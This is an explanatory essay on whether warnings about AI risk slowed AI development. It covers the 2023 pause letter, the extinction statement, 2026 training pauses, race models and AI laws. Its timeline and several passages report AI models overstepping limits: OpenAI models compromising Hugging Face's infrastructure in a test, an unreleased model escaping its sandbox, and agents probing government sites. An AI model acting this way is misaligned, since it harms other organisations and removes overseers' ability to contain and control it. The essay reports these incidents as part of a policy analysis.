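# How warnings about AI risk slowed AI development, weighed against the claims that they sped it up

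## What it means to say that warnings slowed AI down

For more than a decade, researchers, campaigners and company executives have warned that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, including loss of human control or human extinction. Risk advocacy here means any public or private effort to persuade people of that danger. Its supporters and critics disagree about how it has affected the speed of AI development.

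One side holds that the warnings created the AI race. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote in 2022, in Astral Codex Ten's *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, that people worried about AI safety had founded the best AI companies for safety reasons. The other side answers that the warnings are the main reason AI development is restrained at all, and points to the training pauses that the leading developers OpenAI and Anthropic announced in 2026. That autumn, critics made opposing complaints within three weeks about effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. Wang (2026), in *INVESTIGATION*, accused effective altruists of a premeditated campaign for a government-mandated slowdown. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argued that the movement had grown too close to AI companies. Both could be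 partly right, since the same people may have sped up some parts of AI development and slowed others.

Many of the people who warn about AI risk are academics. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of whom had no company ties. Over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's highest prize for the technique behind current AI, both began warning publicly in 2023. Campaign groups also spread the warnings, and Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, acknowledges that many of them are well funded.

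Warnings also come from inside AI companies. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI development. Some employees quit, including Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic over what he called a gamble "with our lives" (quoted in Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). His colleague Evan Hubinger stayed but publicly agreed with him, and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%.

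Some of the people who warn about AI also run AI companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, writes that he founded it partly to pull rival companies toward safer practice. He says this works best from the front of the field, but concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He wants development to slow but calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. The same person can therefore warn about AI, slow it down and speed it up, which makes the warners' effect harder to measure.

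The people warning about AI risk hope to slow the development of frontier models, the most capable AI models in existence when their developers train them. The first and largest stage of training is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of data. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward the model for succeeding at tasks. Capabilities work is the research and engineering that makes AI systems more capable rather than safer. It is hard to separate from safety work in practice, because the same companies, and sometimes the same teams, do both.

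### Four things "slower" can mean

Slowing AI down can mean starting a training run later. Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next model from November 2026 to January, a delay of at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the announcement, in which Amodei said that the company wanted better security and better alignment (a model's fit with what its makers intend) and that no incident had prompted the decision.

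Slowing AI down can mean that a model reaches the public later, and a halt in training can delay later models without delaying the next one. OpenAI halted some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August 2026. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that new models were still due soon but that the halt would affect releases further out. Liu (刘, 2026) reported the remark in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

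A slowdown can also mean that a model is less capable at a given date. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold that August while smaller runs continued, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*. A company that does this might still release on schedule, but with a weaker model than it would otherwise have had.

Finally, slowing AI down can mean that a named milestone arrives later, such as the day when AI does AI research as well as the best humans. This is the meaning closest to what *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calls pacing, which it defines as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level come into being in a given jurisdiction. One proposed tool is a waiting period, a set time after training during which a company may not use a new model to build stronger ones.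 Estimates of the resulting delay mean little unless they specify the milestone. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) projects that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, if the wait began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses a model from the same forecasting group to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by 126 days.

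Warnings can easily delay a model's release without delaying the date when AI reaches a given level of capability. Suppose a company finishes training a model on 1 March and plans to sell it from 1 April. After campaigners raise the alarm, the company holds the model back for testing until 1 July, so customers wait an extra three months. But its researchers have been using the model since 1 March to write code and design experiments for its successor. The successor completes a month-long software project unaided on 1 December, the same day it would have done so without the campaign.

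A three-month delay in releasing a model need not delay work on its successor by three months, or even three days. It could have small effects in either direction. Lost sales might leave less money for computing power, while engineers with no launch to prepare might put the time into the successor. In a real case, Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay moves the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks that figure is slightly too low.

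### Counterfactual, milestone delay and attribution share

To say that warnings slowed AI is to compare the world with one that nobody observed. The counterfactual is what would have happened had nobody given the warnings. When the question is narrower, about a single law or pause, it is what would have happened without that law or pause. Milestone delay is then a subtraction:

milestone delay = actual arrival date − arrival date in the counterfactual

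A positive result is a delay and a negative one a speed-up, so the same measure serves both sides of the dispute.

The counterfactual has to include rivals. Alexander's 2022 post has an example with dates that he made up. Campaigners who shame AI companies will mostly hurt the companies capable of feeling shame. If OpenAI would have built superintelligence in 2040, and shame stops it, Facebook might get there in 2044. OpenAI's own delay is then endless, but the world's is four years. (Alexander doubted that those four years were worth having with a less careful company in the lead. That is a question about whether delay is good, and it leaves the subtraction as it is.)

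Attribution share is the fraction of a delay or speed-up that risk advocacy caused. If a pause delays a milestone by ten days and the share is 30%, the warnings caused three of those days.

The share of a slowdown that warnings caused is hard to estimate, as OpenAI's August halt shows. Hürriyet Daily News reports that the halt had two triggers. OpenAI's models had compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, an AI platform, during an internal test in July, and other tests suggested that an upcoming model might have "critical" hacking ability. Neither was a campaigner's warning. But "critical" is a level in OpenAI's safety framework, the company's published policy tying safeguards or a halt to specified levels of dangerous capability. If such policies exist because of fear of catastrophe, advocacy deserves some credit for the halt. How much depends on whether a company with no such policy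 would also have stopped after its models had attacked another firm, which seems quite possible. Outsiders would also struggle to tell whether a pause was really for safety. Liu reports that online commenters suspected "paused for safety" might become a cover story for training runs that were going badly.

The same delay can also be credited twice. Suppose the halt needed both the July incident and the framework. OpenAI would have continued training if either had been missing, so under a simple counterfactual test, each gets credit for the whole delay. Dividing the delay between them takes judgement, and a range usually reflects the uncertainty better than a single figure.

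### From a warning to a delay

A warning delays a milestone through the decisions of many other people. For it to work through company restraint, managers have to believe the warning, adopt a rule, and keep to it when it costs them money. Rivals then have to refrain from making up the lost progress themselves. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes two pressures that make those last two steps harder: roughly 40% of the US stock market's value depends on expectations about AI, and American companies and policymakers fear that slowing down alone would give China the lead.

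A warning can slow AI through law only if legislators act on it, the statute they pass covers the systems in question, and officials enforce it. Opponents can stop this process early. Johnston writes that after Coxon's resignation, industry insiders and political groups amplified the claim that AI safety concerns were a paid influence operation, and that this claim gained support among several politicians and in the White House.

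Public opinion affects AI development mostly indirectly, when public worry leads politicians, investors or employers to act. Warnings can also reduce the supply of labour by leading researchers to turn down or leave capabilities work. This slows the work only to the extent that equally good researchers do not take their place. The degree to which they do is called replaceability.

The more steps a warning depends on to slow AI down, the less likely it is to succeed. If there are four steps and each works half the time, independently of the others, a warning succeeds once in sixteen attempts. For some years, warnings did seem to have little effect. Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, judged that the 2023 letter calling for a pause had won headlines and "did nothing to slow AI's momentum", and that regulation had not substantially altered the companies'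 long-term ambitions. He was writing in May 2024, two years before the training pauses.

### Slowing down as a neglected option

That early record is thin partly because many worried researchers had not tried to slow AI down. Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI at the research group AI Impacts, made this point in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (22 December 2022). She observed that people who feared extinction from AI were happy to spend a decade and a half designing a safe superintelligence, yet dismissed slowing the dangerous kind as hopelessly ambitious. Her first guess was that people should "probably" try to slow it, but she held no strong view. Her firmest claim was that people should not judge the two projects by such different standards of ambition.

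Grace counted three things as slowing: a fall in the general speed of progress, a shift of effort from riskier to less risky work, and a halt to some kinds of work until there was strong confidence in their safety. She also named most of the routes above, and wrote that broad condemnation of AI progress would "trickle into myriad decisions: job choices, lab policies, national laws".

Her colleagues had stayed away partly for strategic reasons. They feared that slowing careful American companies might let reckless or foreign ones win, and worldwide coordination looked impossible. Many AI researchers were friends of the safety community, so campaigning against their work felt like betrayal and risked the access and goodwill that safety researchers enjoyed. Others thought that safety research went best close to the dangerous systems, or that regulators would understand too little to help. Grace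 also suspected less respectable motives, including a dislike of looking like a Luddite and the hope of living to see AI's benefits.

Grace spent most effort on the fear of losing a race, which she examined with a simple game in which two players choose whether to build. Building costs one unit. If only one player builds, it takes ten units from the other, but any building at all carries a 50% chance of a disaster in which everyone loses ten. A lone builder can then expect −1, against 0 if both hold off. If both build, each expects −6, while a player who holds off as the other builds expects −10. Each player therefore does best by copying the other, and if both expect restraint, neither gains by building. With these payoffs, building is always the better choice when the chance of disaster is below 45%, and never the better choice above 90%. Grace stressed that she had invented the numbers.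 Her point was that "we are in a race" is a claim about the odds, which people had tended to assume.

She also denied that restraint is radical. The US drug regulator barred human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, despite 500,000 strep A deaths a year worldwide. Human cloning has barely progressed anywhere, even though countries have no explicit agreement to restrain it. These cases show that valuable technologies can stall, but they are weaker evidence about AI, because far more is being invested in developing it.

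Grace tentatively suggested that people who worry about AI tend to treat every force as either zero or overwhelming, so they count a delay that cannot last forever as no delay. But a temporary delay still has a length that someone can try to estimate.

### Dates, 2023 to December 2026

- March 2023: an open letter asks AI developers to pause their largest training runs for six months.
- May 2023: Hinton leaves Google to warn about AI.
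- August 2024: the European Union's AI Act enters into force.
- September 2025: California enacts SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks.
- July 2026: OpenAI's models compromise Hugging Face's infrastructure during an internal test.
- Late July 2026: AI company employees publish *Pacing the Frontier*.
- 18 August 2026: OpenAI discloses its halt in reinforcement learning, which Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, dates to after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, or sealed test environment.
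- 8 September 2026: Coxon announces his departure from Anthropic, which put AI safety in the spotlight, as Perrigo (2026), in *The AI Tipping Point*, reports.
- September 2026: Amodei calls for slower development in the first *We Must Pace the Frontier*.
- Late September 2026: OpenAI pauses training of its latest models amid mounting reports of rogue AI agents, according to The Korea Herald's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models* (2026); KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* counts it as the second pause in three months.
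- 30 November 2026: Amodei reveals Anthropic's pretraining delay and calls for legal guardrails, as Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports.
- 2 December 2026: Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, dismisses Anthropic's new 14-day waiting period as wholly inadequate.

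## The 2023 pause letter and the statements that followed

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023) is the best-known attempt to slow AI by warning about it. It is easier to test than most because it named an action and a length of time. It asked all AI labs to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released about a week earlier. The pause had to be public and verifiable and include all key developers. If they could not arrange it quickly, the letter said, governments should impose a moratorium. During the pause, companies and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit.

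*FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the institute did not want to stop all AI research or the use of models already on the market. It also responded to the objection that nobody knew what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant. It proposed using the total computation in a training run as a proxy for power and applying the pause above some threshold. But OpenAI had not published how much computation it used to train GPT-4, so a rival could not have known exactly where the threshold was.

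More than 1,100 people had signed when Kahn (2023) reported the letter in Fortune on 29 March. The institute had counted 27,565 signatures by 5 May, and its list of *FLI Open Letters* gives a later total of 31,810. The letter leaked before the institute was ready, and pranksters added a few false names early on. The genuine signatories included Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI. Three research scientists at Google's DeepMind signed too, but the institute's list of prominent signatories includes nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic and hardly anyone who could have stopped a training run that the letter covered.

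### What the signatories wanted

For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked early signatories why they had signed. They emailed the first hundred signatories with public addresses and nearly every early signatory from MIT. Their 143 emails brought 37 contributions, some through online forms, and they spoke to 21 signatories.

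Almost none of the signatories who responded had signed with much hope of a six-month pause. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that any signatory expected one. More of them wanted a pause than expected it. Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of neuroscience, thought that stepping back would be "a particularly wise decision", but "more than a few" respondents considered six months unrealistic or the wrong remedy. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist, signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line". Most respondents did not share the fear of extinction, and many worried more about misinformation, lost jobs and the power of a few companies.

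People signed the 2023 pause letter mainly to be heard. Some hoped to give developers an excuse to be cautious, and others wanted to rouse regulators or the public. "A thousand signatures won't make a difference. Regulators will," said the robot ethicist Alan Winfield.

Only about a quarter of the people Struckman and Kupiec emailed replied, and they give no exact count of how many respondents wanted a pause. Their sample is also weak evidence about the views of the tens of thousands who signed later. But they did most of the interviews in April and early May 2023, when a pause was still possible in principle, so their respondents were not making excuses for a campaign that had already failed.

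### What the companies did next

No leading company announced a pause. OpenAI came closest to the letter's terms, apparently by coincidence. At an MIT event in mid-April, Sam Altman complained that an earlier version of the letter had described OpenAI as training GPT-5. "We are not and won't for some time," he said, according to SiliconANGLE (2023).

Altman was correcting a mistake, and nothing in his remark suggests that the letter had changed OpenAI's plans. The company had other reasons to wait. Meyer (2023), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman says giant A.I. models are over*, noted that training GPT-4 had reportedly cost $100 million and that Altman now expected to improve models by means other than size. Altman also said that OpenAI was "doing other things on top of GPT-4", as quoted in The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman*. A pause in training larger models would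 not have affected this work, which Altman thought raised safety issues that were left out of the letter.

Google carried on more openly, saying in May 2023 that it was training a new model, Gemini. When it presented the finished model that December, it reported that Gemini beat GPT-4 on most of the benchmarks it had used. Amazon announced its Titan models in April, and Anthropic and Meta released Claude 2 and Llama 2 in July. These three companies could have built their models without breaching the letter's terms, because none of the models was generally stronger than GPT-4.

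The same was true of Musk, who had reportedly incorporated a company called X.AI and bought thousands of Nvidia's AI chips within three weeks of the letter's publication. He launched the company publicly as xAI in July. A newcomer could train models for a long time before overtaking GPT-4, but his purchases made it harder to believe he wanted a slower race. Critics already had grounds for suspicion. Platformer's *The AI industry really should slow down a little*, which supported the letter, cited a Forbes report that Musk was the institute's main funder.

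Gizmodo's *Remember That Letter Calling for a Pause on AI?* (2023) called the supposed pause "more like a firing gun". Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, conceded in *The Pause Letter* (2024) that the companies had not paused and had "if anything" sped up. But the letter may not have caused the speed-up. Microsoft's chief executive had already announced that "a race starts today" in February, the month before the letter.

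Comparing model releases before and after the letter can rule out a large effect. If everyone had stopped for six months, Google would have had no Gemini training run to announce in May. The comparison cannot rule out a small effect, because major releases are rare and irregular. Suppose that the gap between a company's major models has a standard deviation of four months (an invented figure). To have an 80% chance of detecting an average delay of *d* months, at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher would need roughly this many releases:

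number of releases = (2.8 × 4 ÷ *d*)²

Four model releases would be enough to detect a six-month delay, but detecting a two-week delay would require about 500, far more than the number of frontier models released in 2023.

Timing also makes the letter's effect hard to measure. OpenAI waited six months between training GPT-4 and releasing it, so a model that came out in summer 2023 might reflect decisions made before the letter. Investment in AI was also growing rapidly after the success of ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI had launched in November 2022, and the resulting acceleration could have hidden a small delay.

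Reiner thought the letter had slowed companies down a little by giving them "some cover" for caution. He admitted that nobody could know, and he did not work at any of the companies. The letter probably caused almost no direct delay to AI milestones. A delay of a few days or weeks at one company is possible, but there is no good evidence for it.

### Why biologists stopped and AI companies did not

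When asked whether a pause like this had worked before, the institute pointed to research on recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining genetic material from different organisms. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments, including giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics and joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. Scientists observed the moratorium until February 1975, when a conference at Asilomar in California replaced it with safety rules graded by risk.

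Berg's group had an advantage over the institute because its members were offering to stop their own research, while most signatories in 2023 were asking other people to stop. Berg had already shelved one of his own experiments, and two of his co-signatories had helped invent the technique.

Recombinant DNA research also depended heavily on public grants, so a laboratory that ignored its peers risked losing its funding as well as its reputation. Commercial rivalry had barely begun, and Genentech, the first company built on the technique, was not founded until 1976. Biologists competed for discoveries and prizes, but they did not lose customers by waiting seven months. AI companies in 2023, by contrast, had investors to satisfy and risked losing a fast-growing market.

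Few laboratories could do the DNA experiments in 1974, which made it easier to agree and to notice cheating. Few companies could train a model beyond GPT-4 either, and the institute described them as "a very small pool of actors", so the two cases differed less in this respect than they seem to. But private money could add new companies quickly, as Musk was showing, while a new biology laboratory usually needed support from the same public funders as the old ones.

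It is also unclear how much the moratorium delayed biology. The institute argued that such a halt can build public trust and "subsequently accelerate progress". If that happened with recombinant DNA, useful results may have come no later than they would have without the moratorium, and possibly sooner, even though the experiments started later.

### The objections of Ng and LeCun

Two prominent AI researchers, Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, opposed the letter within weeks. Ng had co-founded the Google Brain research team. LeCun led AI research at Meta and had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio. They discussed the letter online, and Ng summarised their case in *Time to Push Back on AI Pessimism*. They considered the feared harms sensational and unrealistic. They thought a pause would be unworkable unless governments enforced it, and that enforcement would do even more damage to competition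 and innovation. They expected a six-month pause to hold back valuable products while making little difference to progress towards human-level AI, which they thought would take decades.

The institute had already answered some of this. It accepted that companies might need governments to step in, and its letter asked for that as a fallback. But it believed that the companies would privately welcome a pause and kept going only because their rivals did, so a public commitment by all of them would relieve the pressure. Ng and LeCun were right about voluntary restraint. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist who signed the letter, told Struckman and Kupiec that he thought a pause was unlikely, partly because the companies did not trust one another to keep to it.

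Their point about decades is weaker. Six months is under 2% of a thirty-year journey but 10% of a five-year one, so the point depends on a forecast that the signatories disputed. The institute also agreed that new rules and institutions would take longer than six months, and hoped that a pause would build the political will for them.

Finally, Ng complained that talk of speculative dangers distracted people from real ones, such as bias and job losses. The institute replied that it cared about both, and the interviews show that many signatories did too. Ng also called the warnings "another form of hype about AI", and critics later developed this argument into the claim that such warnings speed up AI development.

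### Did the letter make worry respectable?

Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who is president of the institute, says he never expected a pause. He told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*, that many people had been anxious about AI but afraid of looking like "Luddite scaremongers", and that his main goal was to make them feel safe discussing whether to slow down. By then, six months after the letter, it was convenient for him to say so, but several signatories had described similar hopes that spring.

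Ng gives better evidence that the campaign worked, since he had no reason to flatter it. He complained that the proposal had received far more attention than it deserved, and that "AI doomsayers" had done much better than optimists at framing the debate. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* judged that the letter had helped make it normal to express deep fears about AI. It also quoted the AI entrepreneur Reid Hoffman, who thought that the letter's authors had lost credibility with developers by "virtue signaling". The letter may have won over outsiders while losing some influence inside the companies.

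But worry about AI would have grown without the letter. For *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) collected 5,846 articles from 18 popular English-language news sites, covering the six months on either side of ChatGPT's launch. The monthly average rose from 132 articles before the launch to 842 after it, with a clear jump around the launch, four months before the letter. Two people also classified a sample of sentences that mentioned a danger. AI was the source in about a third of the sentences from before the launch and about two thirds of those from after it.

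Much of this new alarm concerned fraud, cheating and abuse, which people could see for themselves once they had tried the chatbot. But broad or unspecified threats from AI also roughly doubled as a share of the sampled sentences, and language about warning became three times as common. Advocates are more likely to have contributed to these increases. The data run to 31 May 2023, so they include the letter and its aftermath, but Ryazanov and colleagues do not try to separate the letter's influence from ChatGPT's. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) found that articles in Sweden about short-term risks increased much more after ChatGPT than articles about long-term ones, which suggests that a good chatbot does not by itself make people fear extinction.

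The pause letter had a visible effect in a few places. In April 2023, members of the European Parliament who were working on the EU's AI Act published their own open letter, promising rules for very powerful AI and calling for a summit. Meyer describes them as "partly inspired" by the pause letter, though they called it "unnecessarily alarmist". The Act was already two years into drafting, so at most the pause letter changed its contents or urgency.

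Even without the letter, GPT-4 would have impressed and frightened people, and Hinton's departure from Google in May, for which he had his own reasons, would have made news. The letter probably brought the public argument about slowing AI forward by weeks or months and gave it a simple demand that journalists and pollsters could repeat. These effects on the debate did not in themselves delay AI development.

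### One sentence about extinction

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement urging the world to make preventing human extinction from AI "a global priority", as with pandemics and nuclear war. It did not call for a pause. The *Statement on AI Risk* gives its purpose as making the most severe risks easier to talk about and showing how many experts took them seriously.

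It differed from the March letter in who signed it. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, the heads of three leading AI companies, all signed a warning that their industry's technology might kill everyone. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn* reported that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed. Hinton and Bengio were among them. LeCun did not sign, as IT Brew's *AI CEOs sign statement warning they're ushering in risk of extinction* (2023) noted, and neither did any leader from Meta.

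The executives gave up little by signing the statement, and none of their three companies stopped training afterward. The signatories also include Igor Babuschkin and Tony Wu, two co-founders of xAI, which launched six weeks after the statement. Critics, including Meredith Whittaker of the messaging service Signal, objected that some of the people calling for caution could pause on their own. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) records this complaint, along with the computer scientist Joanna Bryson's charge that the statement was "openly regulatory interference".

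Because the statement made no specific demand, nobody can test whether companies complied with it. Any indirect effect is also hard to isolate, because Altman had told the US Senate two weeks earlier that AI could go badly wrong and needed regulation, and the Center's own press release cited a poll in which 61% of Americans already believed that AI threatened humanity's future. But the statement made the fear of extinction hard to dismiss as an outsider's fantasy, which neither ChatGPT alone nor the pause letter, which few industry leaders had signed, would have done. Although it demanded less than the letter, the statement probably deserves more credit in this respect.

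### The call to prohibit superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute made a broader demand on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). Its Statement on Superintelligence called for a prohibition on developing AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could proceed safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The statement set these conditions instead of a period of months, as the 2023 letter had, but did not say who would decide when developers had met them.

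Russell, who signed again, described it as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures (Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). The other signatories included Hinton, Bengio, five Nobel laureates, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, a national security adviser to President Obama. More than 50,000 people had signed by the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, which called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety.

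Opponents called such a prohibition unfeasible, again for fear of losing the lead to China. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) tests this objection with a more elaborate version of Grace's game. Two states each choose to race or to pause, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Both race if their leaders think losing control of AI would do little harm compared with the benefit of winning, and both pause if their leaders think the harm would be enormous. Estimates between these extremes produce cases like Grace's, where each state does best by copying the other, and cases where the state that is ahead pauses while the one behind races to catch up.

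In this model, a public warning can slow AI by making leaders expect more harm from it, even if the true danger stays the same. Roussel and colleagues argue that this expected harm is rising, though they concede that there currently seems to be little room for a moratorium. They cite the 2023 letter and the extinction statement as part of their evidence. This support is weak because the signatures are evidence of the signatories' fears rather than those of heads of government, and because two of the seven authors work for the institute that organised the letter.

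Nobody has shown that the 2025 statement changed any company's plans. Even a company that accepted its wording might have kept training larger models as before, without agreeing that it was building superintelligence. The training pauses of 2026 came within a year, but by then models had also become far more capable, and OpenAI's had broken into another company's systems. The statement's clearest achievement was political. By October 2025 people as far apart as Bannon and Rice could publicly endorse a halt to the most ambitious AI projects, whereas the 2023 letter had taken care to present its proposal as a brief and limited pause.

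## How warnings turned into laws, and what the laws slowed

Governments began to respond to the warnings within months. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) records that in September 2023 Oliver Dowden, then the UK's deputy prime minister, repeated the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement word for word to the United Nations General Assembly. Few links between warnings and official action are so easy to see. Most of the laws that followed had several causes, and most require companies to describe what they are doing, which takes little time.

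The British government had already announced £100 million in early 2023 for a taskforce that became the AI Safety Institute (Kraus, 2025, *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*). Its first chair was Ian Hogarth, an investor who had argued in the Financial Times that April for slowing the race to "God-like AI". In November the UK hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, where the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that AI could do catastrophic harm. The US launched its own institute that month, and Japan, Canada and South Korea later announced theirs.

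Without the warnings, there would probably have been no AI safety summit in 2023, and no safety institutes until later. But the institutes study and test models, and have no power to stop a company from releasing one. Their testing can also take place while a company is still preparing for a release. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes how British and American government testers examined the company's Fable 5 in the weeks before its launch in June 2026. There is no sign that this delayed the launch.

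### From the warnings to the statute book

President Biden signed an executive order on AI two days before the Bletchley summit. It required developers of very large models to tell the government about their training plans, their security and the results of their safety tests. The order's definition of the models it covered included those that might evade human control through deception, a fear that risk advocates had spent years explaining to officials. Druzin and colleagues are therefore too harsh when they argue that the order fell far short because it dealt only with matters such as fraud, disinformation, cybersecurity and jobs.

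The warnings contributed less to the EU's AI Act. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and France suggested extending it to general-purpose models (those that can do many kinds of task) about six months before ChatGPT came out. But in late 2023, France joined Germany and Italy in arguing that companies should regulate such models themselves. Kraus connects the reversal to Mistral, a French AI company that had raised €105 million that June. Cédric O, a Mistral co-founder and former minister from President Macron's party, warned that the costs of compliance "could kill Mistral".

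The rules survived in a lighter form. The warnings of 2023 came too late to prompt the rules but may have helped save them, through members of the European Parliament partly inspired by the pause letter. Druzin and colleagues object that the Act does not directly confront extinction, but it does mention problems of control among the risks of general-purpose models. The Commission's 2025 code of practice also lists loss of control as one of four risks that the largest developers must assess.

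California is the clearest case of risk advocates writing law. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored SB 1047, a bill to prevent catastrophes caused by very large models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, after much of the industry opposed it. Exactly a year later, he signed SB 53, a bill by the same state senator. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating amendments that brought it close to SB 53.

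SB 1047 and the first version of RAISE would have forbidden a company to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Warnings led both states to legislate, but neither of the laws now on the books contains that prohibition, which was the provision most likely to hold back a model.

Anthropic supported the weaker approach at the time, backing laws that made companies disclose their safety procedures, including SB 53, RAISE and Illinois's SB 315. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explains in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from June 2026, that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 exactly what form the risks would take, so detailed rules might have imposed useless work while missing the real dangers.

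### What the rules require

Most of these rules rely on a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a legal duty applies. The thresholds are counted in single arithmetic operations, so the numbers are enormous.

| Rule | Models covered | Main duties | Highest penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's executive order | Over 10²⁶ operations | Report training plans, security and test results | None of its own | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
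| EU AI Act, rules for the largest general-purpose models | Over 10²⁵ operations | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties began in August 2025 and the Commission's power to fine a year later |
| California SB 1047 | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training costs | Write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down, both before training; hire outside auditors; release nothing that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | 10% of the cost of the training computation, 30% for repeat violations | Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
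| California SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ operations, with the heaviest duties for companies earning over $500 million a year | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; report serious incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Over 10²⁶ operations, from companies earning over $500 million a year | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, $3 million for repeat violations | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
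| Trump's executive order of June 2026 | Models with advanced hacking ability, as judged by the National Security Agency | Voluntary: give the government up to 30 days' access | None | Officials finalised the details in August 2026 |

Reporting duties hardly delay a model. Staff can write the documents while training continues, and a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run can afford to hire more lawyers. A duty to test before release can delay a model, but only by the time the required tests add to those the company would have run anyway. A power to block a release can cause a delay with no fixed end. The European Commission has such a power, and can restrict a general-purpose model or order its withdrawal from the European market if the model poses a serious risk. No American statute in the table gives officials a similar power.

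An invented example shows how little has to wait. A common estimate of training computation is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Suppose a company trains a model with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) on 20 trillion tokens (the fragments of text it learns from). That takes about 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, which is over every threshold in the table. Training ends on 1 March 2027, and the company plans to sell the model from 1 April.

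The company has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass 10²⁵ operations. The training run reaches that point a twelfth of the way through and continues while staff complete the notification. California and New York require a published safety framework, which the company has had since its last model. California also requires a report on the new model by the day of its release, but a small team can write that in March, so none of these requirements has caused a delay so far.

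The EU's testing rules might delay the model's release in Europe. If they require a week of tests beyond those the company had planned for March, European customers will get the model on 8 April.

Trump's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, could add more delay if the company chooses to take part. It gives the government up to 30 days with a model before the developer releases it to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The public may have to wait longer because the partners come first, though news reports often describe the 30 days as the period before public release. If the government gets the model on 1 March and uses all its time, partners receive it on 31 March. If they then have it to themselves for two weeks, a public launch planned for 1 April moves to 14 April, 13 days late.

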